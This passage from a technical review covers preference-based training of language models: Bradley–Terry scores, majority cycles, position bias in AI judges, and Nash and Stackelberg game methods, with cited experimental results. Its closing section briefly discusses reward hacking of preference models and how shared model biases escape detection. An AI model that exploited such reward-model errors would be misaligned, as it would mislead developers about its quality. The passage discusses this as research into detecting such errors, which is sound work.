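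Under a Borda count, an extra voter who ranks an answer first can't hurt it. Holliday and colleagues found that such a voter can hurt the answer in penalised training on Bradley–Terry scores. They used CoVal, an OpenAI dataset of 1,399 prompts, each with four answers ranked by about 17 people. In one case, adding a person who ranked an answer first reduced the trained model's probability of giving that answer from 87% to 27%. The extra ranking also changed the other answers' scores, and the usual penalty weight of 0.1 multiplies every change in a score gap by ten.

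Most prompts had no such problem, because a single person could rarely change any probability by even one percentage point. Among the prompts where one person could, 14% to 20% had a reversal of this kind. The starting models gave nearly all their probability to one or two of the four answers. When Holliday and colleagues gave all four answers the same starting probability, the reversals became negligible.

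### Which answers were in the comparison

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extends the Borda result to data in which some answers are more common than others. Each win then counts in proportion to how common the defeated answer is, so a third answer can determine which of two others scores higher.

In their example, two equally large groups assign these utilities to three answers:

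| Answer | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| B | 1 | 9 | 5.0 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |

Each group chooses according to its own Bradley–Terry model. Overall, B beats A 50.2% to 49.8%, but A beats C 57% of the time, while B beats C only 52% of the time. If A and B are equally common in the data, training ranks B first when C makes up 2% of the answers and A first when C makes up 4%. Such a small change reverses the ranking only because A and B are almost tied.

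To find out how often this might happen with real opinions, Shirali and colleagues used 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated utilities for the answer options in groups with different political leanings, then calculated how the Borda ranking would change if some options appeared more often in comparisons. The ranking could change on 306 questions (20%), and the top option on 136. In half of the 306 cases, moving 23% of the sampling probability between options was enough to change the ranking. The researchers deliberately looked for shifts that would have this effect, and they did not test trained reward models.

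In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) compare the best average utility a language model could achieve with what it achieves after training on Bradley–Terry scores. Their theorem implies that the best average utility is at most about 5.5 times what training achieves if people choose the best possible answer over the worst 99% of the time, the two answers in each pair are drawn independently, and training has no penalty for drift.

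With a limit on drift, the loss can be much larger. In Gölz and colleagues' proof, nearly all comparisons involve a popular answer, C. Most people like A a little and B not at all, while a tiny minority loves B. Both A and B usually lose to C, but the minority's votes give B slightly more wins than A. A and B are rarely compared with each other, so the best fit gets that pair wrong and scores B higher. If the starting model almost never produces C, training can only shift it between A and B, and the scores shift it toward B, although A has a far higher average utility.

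Gölz and colleagues prove that the loss has no upper limit if the data pair particular answers with each other more often than chance would. These are worst cases, and typical losses could be much smaller. But developers choose pairs selectively. For example, Chatbot Arena shows new and highly ranked systems more often than others.

### Position bias in the training labels

When an AI judge labels the pairs, its position bias becomes part of the training data. The effect on the reward model depends on how the developer orders the answers.

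The earlier judge adds 2 to the log odds of whichever answer comes first. If the order is random, an answer that is better by 0.5 still wins more often than it loses, but its win rate is 55% instead of the 62% it would have with an unbiased judge. For a single pair, the bias therefore acts mostly as noise. Putting the better answer's win rate two standard errors above 50% would take about 350 labels from this judge, compared with about 60 from an unbiased one.

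Random order can still cause a wrong ranking when the reward model has to compare two answers through others. Suppose A, B, D and C have values of 4, 3.9, 2 and 0, and the data contain only the pairs A–D, D–C and B–C. Random order shrinks small differences proportionally more than large ones, so the step from C to B becomes 2.64, while the two smaller steps from C to D and from D to A add up to only 2.10. The fit therefore ranks B above A. The judge's values are consistent, and the error comes from position bias combined with the choice of pairs.

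The problem is worse when an answer's position depends on its source. Suppose a developer compares a new model's answers with an old model's and always puts the new model's first. With the same bias of 2, the new model's answer wins 73% of the time even when it is worse by 1. The labels then look as if every answer from the new model were 2 points better than it is. Xing proves that Bradley–Terry scores can fit this kind of default exactly, by adding a fixed amount to the score of each favoured answer. The log odds around every loop still sum to zero, so a test for cycles wouldn't reveal the problem, but a swap test would.

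The reward model isn't told which model wrote an answer, but it can learn to recognise the new model's style. For example, if the new model uses more headings, headings will raise an answer's score, and a language model trained on that score will use more of them. This can happen even if the order varies. If the new model's answer comes first in 75% of comparisons, it will beat an equally good answer 69% of the time, which corresponds to a bonus of 0.8. Randomising the order separately for each pair removes this link between position and source.

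### Removing labels that form cycles

Developers could also try to remove inconsistent labels before training. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this in *ELSPR*, though for a judge that compares two answers rather than for a reward model. They collected answers from 14 AI systems to the AlpacaEval questions and had a large language model, Qwen2.5-Max, compare every pair of answers to each question in both orders. If the two verdicts disagreed, they treated the pair as a tie.

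Yu and colleagues' filter looks for groups of answers connected in a loop by wins and ties. Within each group, it ranks the answers by their number of wins, counting ties, and treats answers with equal numbers as tied. It then keeps only the verdicts that agree with the new ranking, which were about 80% of the total. They trained a smaller judge, Qwen2.5-7B, separately on all the verdicts, the kept verdicts, and a random 80%, and tested each version on answers from seven other systems.

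| Training data | Test answers in an inconsistent group |
|---|---|
| All verdicts | 59.9% |
| Random 80% | 60.1% |
| Filtered verdicts | 46.7% |

These averages cover five sets of questions, with training and test questions from the same set. Across all combinations of training and test sets, filtering reduced the average figure from 64.3% to 50.5%. The random removal shows that the improvement didn't come simply from having fewer labels.

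The percentages are far higher than the cycle rates in other studies because they are shares of answers rather than of triples. A single verdict that contradicts an otherwise perfect ranking of seven answers can put all seven in one group. Ties, including those that position bias causes, can also create a group without any cycle.

Position bias may also explain part of the improvement. When the judge gives conflicting verdicts in the two orders, at most one of them can agree with the new ranking, so the filter removes at least one. The filter therefore removes many labels that reflect position bias along with those that form cycles. A control that removed only conflicting verdicts would have shown how much the search for cycles added.

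The trained judge became more consistent, but its average agreement with human labels rose only from 66.5% to 67.1%. The test used only about 650 questions, so a difference this small could be chance. When the prompt allowed ties, the share of answers in inconsistent groups fell with filtering on four of the five question sets but rose from 83.2% to 85.9% on the fifth.

The method needs far more labels than most developers collect. Comparing every pair of 14 answers in both orders takes 182 calls per question. Many preference datasets have only two answers per prompt, and a cycle requires at least three.

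### When disagreement is information

Yu and colleagues say their filter removes low-quality data, but their explanation of why cycles arise suggests that some of the removed data are sound. They imagine three answers that rank A > B > C on rigour, C > A > B on vividness and B > C > A on richness, the same rankings as in the cyclic example. A judge that prefers whichever answer wins on two of the three criteria will always choose A over B, B over C and C over A, without making any mistake.

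Given these verdicts, the filter would count one win for each answer, treat all three as tied, and delete every label. The remaining labels would give a reward model no evidence that the answers differ, let alone that each is best on some criterion. The same would happen if the three rankings came from three groups of people. If the cycle came from carelessness or from differences too small for the judge to detect, deleting the labels would lose much less information. The verdicts alone don't show which explanation is right, so developers would need to know who made each judgment or which criterion they used.

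With that information, discarding disagreement can sometimes be the right choice. Suppose one person from each group labels every pair and each group follows its own Bradley–Terry model. Shirali and colleagues show that, among the pairs on which everyone agrees,

log odds that all choose A rather than B = sum of the groups' utility differences

Suppose one group values A at 3 more than B and the other values A at 1 less than B, so the average difference is 1. Pooling all the labels gives a score gap of only 0.45. If we keep only the pairs on which both groups agree, the groups' odds multiply, so their log odds add up to 2. Dividing by the number of groups then gives the correct average of 1.

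Shirali and colleagues tested this by training Llama-3-8B reward models on labels from three simulated groups with different length preferences. Training on unanimous labels raised agreement with the groups' average utility from 89.6% to 93.9%. To get enough of these labels, they sampled each group's choices repeatedly until all three agreed, which would be expensive with real people. They suggest training a separate reward model for each group and averaging the scores, which uses every label but requires developers to know which group each labeller belongs to.

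## Can preference-based training do without a scale?

Developers can avoid the distortions of a scalar fit by training on comparison probabilities directly. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) replaces the reward model with a preference model, a network that reads a prompt and two answers and outputs the probability that a randomly chosen person would prefer the first. An AI judge can also estimate this probability. Because the model estimates each pair's probability separately, its ideal output doesn't depend on which pairs are common in the data, though with limited data it will be less accurate on rare ones.

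### A game between two language models

Without scores, "the best answer" needs another definition, and Munos and colleagues take theirs from game theory. Two language models answer the same prompt, and each one's payoff is the probability that its answer is preferred. If the models give answer y with probabilities π(y) and π′(y), the first model's win rate is

P(π over π′) = Σ π(y) × π′(y′) × P(y over y′)

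where the sum runs over all pairs of answers. Training looks for the π with the highest win rate against its most damaging opponent. The two payoffs add up to 1 and both players have the same options, so this π wins at least half the time against any opponent. If both players use it, neither can gain by changing, which makes it a Nash equilibrium.

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two times in three, and a model gives the three answers with probabilities a, b and c. An opponent that always gives the same answer has one of these win rates:

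- Always A: 1/2 + (b − c)/6
- Always B: 1/2 + (c − a)/6
- Always C: 1/2 + (a − b)/6

If none of these exceeds one half, then b is at most c, c is at most a, and a is at most b. All three must therefore be equal, so the only equilibrium is to give each answer a third of the time.

The mixture changes smoothly with the population. Suppose 34% of people rank the answers A, B, C, while 33% rank them B, C, A and 33% rank them C, A, B. The equilibrium gives A 34% of the time, B 32% and C 34%. A model trained on a Bradley–Terry fit to comparisons in which each pair is equally common, with no penalty for drift, would always answer A. If one percentage point of the population moved from the first group to the second, the trained model would always answer B.

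When one answer beats every other, the game picks it. In Xing's example, A narrowly beats both rivals, so the game picks A, whereas Bradley–Terry training ranks B first. But the game uses only how often people prefer an answer, not how strongly. The college chatbot whose users mostly dislike reading about Pell Grants would still leave the grants out, because the answer without them wins 80% of comparisons.

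In practice developers add the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, to both players. The game then has exactly one equilibrium, which *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* identifies as a quantal response equilibrium, where better answers are more likely but not certain. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) describes it as the target of all the game-based training methods it covers. With a penalty weight λ, it satisfies

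new probability of y = starting probability of y × exp( win rate of y against the new model / λ ) / Z

This is the formula for penalised training on a reward model, with a win rate in place of the score. The win rate is also one number per answer, but it changes as the model being trained changes.

### Training without going in circles

In each training step, the language model writes one answer and an opponent writes another. The preference model estimates the probability that the first answer beats the second. Apart from the effect of the penalty, the update makes the first answer more likely if this probability is above one half and less likely if it is below.

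The obvious opponent to train against is a copy of the current model, but training may not settle if the preferences form a cycle. If C beats A, B beats C, and A beats B, a model that mostly answers A learns to answer C, then B, then A again. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) reports such oscillations in simulated training on cyclic preferences generated from human feedback. They grew as training reinforced the model's own earlier outputs more strongly, although not every cyclic set of preferences produced them.

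In Nash-MD, Munos and colleagues use an opponent that blends the current model with the starting one. They prove that the method converges to the penalised equilibrium if training can adjust every answer's probability separately, which a neural network can't do exactly. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) measures how far a model is from equilibrium with a duality gap, which is zero at the equilibrium. If a model always answers A in the cycle above, the best opponent wins two times in three, so the gap is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3.

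Munos and colleagues trained models against several opponents on a summarisation task, with the language model PaLM 2 as judge. The judge preferred the best Nash-MD model to one trained on an ordinary reward model in 59.8% of comparisons. It preferred a model trained against the current version of itself in 48.9%, and one trained against the fixed starting model in 14.8%. The researchers warn that these results don't show the game is better than a reward model, since the two approaches used different evaluators that may have differed in quality.

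### How likely are cycles in group preferences?

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, ask when a scalar reward can represent a group's preferences. They require only that the score rank one answer above another whenever a majority prefers it. They prove that, if there are no exact ties, such a score exists if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. This requirement is the ordinal claim applied to a group, so it is weaker than what Bradley–Terry assumes.

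In simulations with three answers, about 6% of the possible ways to divide a population among the six rankings produce a cycle. If at least three labellers each rank n answers at random, the probability of a cycle is at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n), where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants, so a cycle becomes almost certain as n grows.

If three labellers rank three answers at random, the chance of a majority cycle is 1 in 18, because 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings produce one. A hundred answers contain 33 triples that share no answers, and random rankings make these triples independent. The chance that none of them is a cycle is (17/18)³³, or about 15%. With 300 answers, it is 0.3%. Counting overlapping triples would lower both figures.

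Liu, Long and colleagues extend the result to labellers who favour some answers. Each answer has a positive weight. A labeller ranks the answers by picking the top one with probability proportional to its weight, then picking each next one the same way from those left. If the weights stay within fixed limits, cycles still become almost certain as the number of answers grows.

But these weights are a utility scale. In this model, the chance that a labeller ranks A above B is A's weight divided by the sum of the two weights, which is the Bradley–Terry formula. The cycles arise because a fixed panel's majority votes are noisy measurements of that scale. If no two answers had the same weight, adding enough labellers for the same set of answers would make the cycles disappear. The theorem shows that no score can reproduce all the majority votes of a small panel on many answers, but not that the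 population the panel was drawn from lacks a scale.

The same paper shows that, with a penalty close to zero, the game's solution is a mixture of answers exactly when no answer beats every other. Without ties, the mixture contains at least three answers. With three labellers, the chance that one of n answers beats all the others falls roughly as 1/√n, so when there are many answers the solution is usually a mixture. Liu, Long and colleagues present mixtures as a way to preserve minority preferences, whereas fully optimising a reward tends to produce a single answer.

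That protection holds only when no answer beats all the others. In one example, three answers form a cycle and a fourth beats each of them, with 53%, 52% and 51% of the vote. The game always gives the fourth answer, so the large minorities who prefer another answer never get it.

### Letting one model answer second

An even mixture also gives each person their favourite answer only a third of the time. In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025), the players move in turn. A Leader answers first, then a Follower sees that answer and tries to beat it. Such games are named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg.

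In the three-way cycle, the Follower replies to A with C, to C with B, and to B with A. The Leader does best with the answer that loses to its reply by the smallest margin, which is the favourite of the largest group. If the groups are equal, any first answer is equally good, and a user who keeps asking for another answer sees their favourite within two attempts 67% of the time and within three attempts every time. Repeated draws from the even mixture give 56% and 70%. The advantage in this example comes from avoiding repeats, because a model that drew from the mixture without repeating an answer would also reach 67% and 100%.

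Pásztor and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model. The Leader tied with Nash-MD, winning 50.3% of comparisons. The Follower, revising the Leader's answers, won 59.4% against Nash-MD and 65.6% against a standard reinforcement-learning baseline. A second attempt alone doesn't explain this, because Nash-MD's revisions of its own answers won only 49.3%. Training to revise seems to help, but it could help just as much if people's preferences fitted a scale perfectly. The same preference model also supplied the training signal and judged the comparisons.

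They then trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, using a Skywork judge for feedback. Its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 8.8% to 35.0% for the Leader and 44.6% for the Follower, compared with 33.4% for a version trained with direct preference optimization. Without the length correction, direct preference optimization scored highest at 40.2%, followed by the Follower at 34.5% and the Leader at 25.6%. The Follower's accuracy on IFEval, a test of following checkable instructions, was 61.9%, down from the starting model's 67.5%.

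### One vector for each answer

A preference model that reads two answers together needs a separate call for every pair. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid this with a general preference model, which reads each answer alone and gives it a vector, a list of numbers. In the simplest version the vectors are (a₁, a₂) for answer A and (b₁, b₂) for answer B, and

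log odds of A over B = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁

Swapping A and B reverses the sign and nothing else, a property called antisymmetry. The model therefore has no position bias.

For vectors of length 1, the formula gives the sine of the anticlockwise angle from A's vector to B's. If A, B and C point in directions 0°, 120° and 240°, the log odds of A over B, B over C and C over A are all 0.87. Each answer beats the next 70% of the time, so the vectors represent a cycle. Bradley–Terry is a special case in which the vectors are (r(A), 1) and (r(B), 1), since the formula then reduces to r(A) − r(B). For vectors with more entries, the formula adds up several such terms. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues prove that with enough terms, the model can represent any pattern of log odds among a finite set of answers.

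To test this, they built cycles from a dataset that rates each answer on honesty, truthfulness, helpfulness and instruction following. They switched criteria from pair to pair, so that A might beat B on honesty while B beat C on helpfulness. The vector model predicted these preferences with 100% accuracy, and the Bradley–Terry model with 50% to 63%. A model that gives each answer a single score can predict at most two of the three pairs in a cycle correctly, which limits its accuracy to 67%. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues compare the Bradley–Terry result to random guessing, but 63% is close to that limit. The test confirms that vectors can represent cycles, but it doesn't show that ordinary preference data contain many of them.

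### Separating the ranking from the cycles

Vectors can fail to represent preferences in which one answer beats every member of a cycle. With two numbers per answer, A beats B if B lies less than 180° anticlockwise from A. If D beats A, B and C, all three lie in the same half circle, so they have a clear order and can't form a cycle. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that longer vectors can represent some of these cases, but that for any fixed length there is a cycle for which they fail.

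Their model adds an ordinary score to the vectors:

log odds of A over B = r(A) − r(B) + (vector comparison of A and B)

D can now have a high score while the vectors represent the cycle among the others. The method relies on a theorem that any antisymmetric set of log odds can be split into a transitive part and a cyclic part. When every pair is weighted equally, this split is the same as HodgeRank's, and an answer's transitive score is its average log odds against all answers, including itself, for which the log odds are zero.

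The split fully separates the overall ranking from cyclic preferences only if the vectors average to zero. In one trained model, Huang and colleagues found an average of about (0.13, −0.51). Its length is 0.53, compared with 1 for each individual vector. They acknowledge that the vector part therefore also contains information about the overall ranking. This means its size doesn't measure how cyclic people's preferences are.

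### Do the gains come from modelling cycles?

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues report that their vector model scores 82.3% on RewardBench and a Bradley–Terry model scores 74.9%, both built on Gemma-2B. With Llama-3.1-8B, they score 91.9% and 90.6%. When Huang and colleagues retrained both kinds of model on Gemma-2B, the vector model scored 81.0% and Bradley–Terry 79.8%. With this stronger baseline, the vector model's lead shrank from 7.4 points to 1.2.

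On the harder RewardBench 2, the combined model scored 57.6% with Gemma-2B, against 55.9% for Bradley–Terry and 56.4% for the best vector model. With Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 71.0%, against 70.1% for each of the other two. These gains are small, and they can't come from predicting cycles, because the benchmarks test whether a model prefers correct answers to incorrect ones. The extra numbers may make the network easier to train or more flexible.

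The effects on trained language models are also mixed. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for three rounds with each kind of preference model, in four combinations of preference-model size and training method. In all four, training with the vector model rather than Bradley–Terry led to a higher raw win rate on AlpacaEval after the third round, but a lower length-corrected rate. It also led to answers 17% to 65% longer. In one combination, the raw rate was 45.6% with the vector model and 42.1% with Bradley–Terry, while the corrected rates were 36.1% and 40.0%.

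Huang and colleagues trained a similar model by self-play. For each prompt, the model wrote five answers, and training made an answer more likely the more often it beat the model's own answers. They also tried a schedule that emphasises the transitive part early in training. The table shows results after three rounds. AlpacaEval figures are length-corrected win rates, Arena-Hard is a set of difficult prompts, and MT-Bench scores are out of 10.

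| Preference model | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 33.1% | 29.9% | 8.07 |
| Gemma-2B, Bradley–Terry | 40.1% | 40.9% | 8.08 |
| Gemma-2B, vectors | 40.3% | 42.1% | 7.70 |
| Gemma-2B, score and vectors | 43.0% | 43.6% | 8.11 |
| Gemma-2B, score and vectors with schedule | 44.8% | 46.8% | 8.24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Bradley–Terry | 40.6% | 43.7% | 7.99 |
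| Llama-3.1-8B, vectors | 41.1% | 41.2% | 7.55 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, score and vectors | 40.6% | 44.6% | 8.21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, score and vectors with schedule | 41.9% | 44.7% | 7.86 |

The full method beats Bradley–Terry on AlpacaEval by 4.7 points with the smaller preference model but by only 1.3 with the larger one. Without the schedule, the method no longer leads with the larger model.

The schedule suggests that much of the gain comes from something other than the cyclic part. In round t, it multiplies the transitive part by 1 + 1/√t and the cyclic part by 1 − 1/√t. The weights in the first round are 2 and 0, so training ignores the cyclic part. Yet after that round the method already led Bradley–Terry on AlpacaEval, by 3.0 points with the smaller preference model and 1.0 with the larger. The cyclic part always has the smaller weight, and by the third round the weights are 1.58 and 0.42.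 When Huang and colleagues reversed the schedule and began with the cyclic part alone, the final win rate with the larger preference model was 38.7%, compared with 41.9% for the normal schedule and 40.6% for equal weights.

A control that trains the combined model and then removes its cyclic part in every round could settle whether the gains depend on that part. If the gains remained, they would come from a better ranking or stronger training signals. Signal strength matters because doubling the score has much the same effect as lightening the penalty.

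### The case for a single score

Ranking 100 answers with a reward model takes 100 calls, while a judge that compares every pair needs 4,950, or twice that to see each pair in both orders. Vector models can represent cycles and also need only 100 calls, so the extra calls are an argument against judges that read pairs, not against modelling cycles.

A score is also easier to reuse than pairwise comparisons. Developers can store it, rank a new answer by scoring it once, and pick the best of any set of candidates by taking the highest score. If pairwise comparisons form a cycle, no candidate is best, and developers need another rule, such as picking the highest average win rate. Under that rule, adding a candidate can change the winner even if the new candidate doesn't win. Self-play training also reduces each answer's comparisons to an average win rate.

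The strongest reason to keep a scale may be that cycles are often mistakes. In *Voting with the Graph*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had AI judges compare four answers to each prompt in RewardBench 2. GPT-5.2's verdicts contained a cycle on 5.0% of prompts and DeepSeek-V3.2's on 8.2%. The researchers attribute these cycles mainly to random error and remove them during training. For each prompt, their method finds an ordering that agrees with as many verdicts as it can, discards the verdicts that contradict it, and rewards each answer by its remaining wins minus its remaining losses.

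They trained Qwen3-14B this way on 1,000 prompts, with a larger Qwen model as judge. Its Arena-Hard score was 52.9, compared with 49.1 before training and 48.4 after training on the plain pairwise verdicts. But training with rewards from Elo ratings, which summarise the verdicts with one score per answer, gave 52.0. The reported uncertainty is 1.1 points for both methods, so removing cycles may be no better than averaging them out with a scalar fit.

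Their noise model assumes that the cycles are random, and this experiment doesn't test that assumption. A cycle caused by competing criteria, like the one in Yu and colleagues' example, would recur every time, and the method would still discard one of its verdicts. Repeating the comparisons would help separate the two cases, since random errors should change between runs. The low cycle rates among verdicts that survive a swap test suggest that noise and position bias explain many of the cycles in AI judgments, though some may be real.

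### Training against an unreliable preference model

Replacing a reward model with a preference model doesn't remove the risk of reward hacking. Pásztor and colleagues list their method's dependence on an accurate preference model as a main limitation.

Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, use a Stackelberg game to find such errors. They train several preference models on the same human labels and measure how much the models' predictions vary on a pair of answers. The Leader writes an answer meant to keep the models in agreement whatever it is compared with, and the Follower then writes an alternative to make them disagree as much as possible. Developers can ask people to label the pairs with the most disagreement and add those labels to the training data.

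The targets are pairs on which people clearly prefer one answer but the models' average prediction favours the other. Requiring a clear preference excludes near-ties, where a reversal matters little. In small experiments that used synthetic "true" preferences instead of people's, prediction errors were larger where disagreement was greater. The trained players also found more of the target pairs on new prompts than the untrained models.

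Disagreement can't reveal an error that all the models share. If every model gives A an 80% chance of beating B, they agree perfectly, even if 80% of people prefer B. This could easily happen with AI-generated labels. If the judge that wrote them favours long answers, all the preference models are likely to learn the same bias, and there would be no disagreement to make the game send those pairs to a person.
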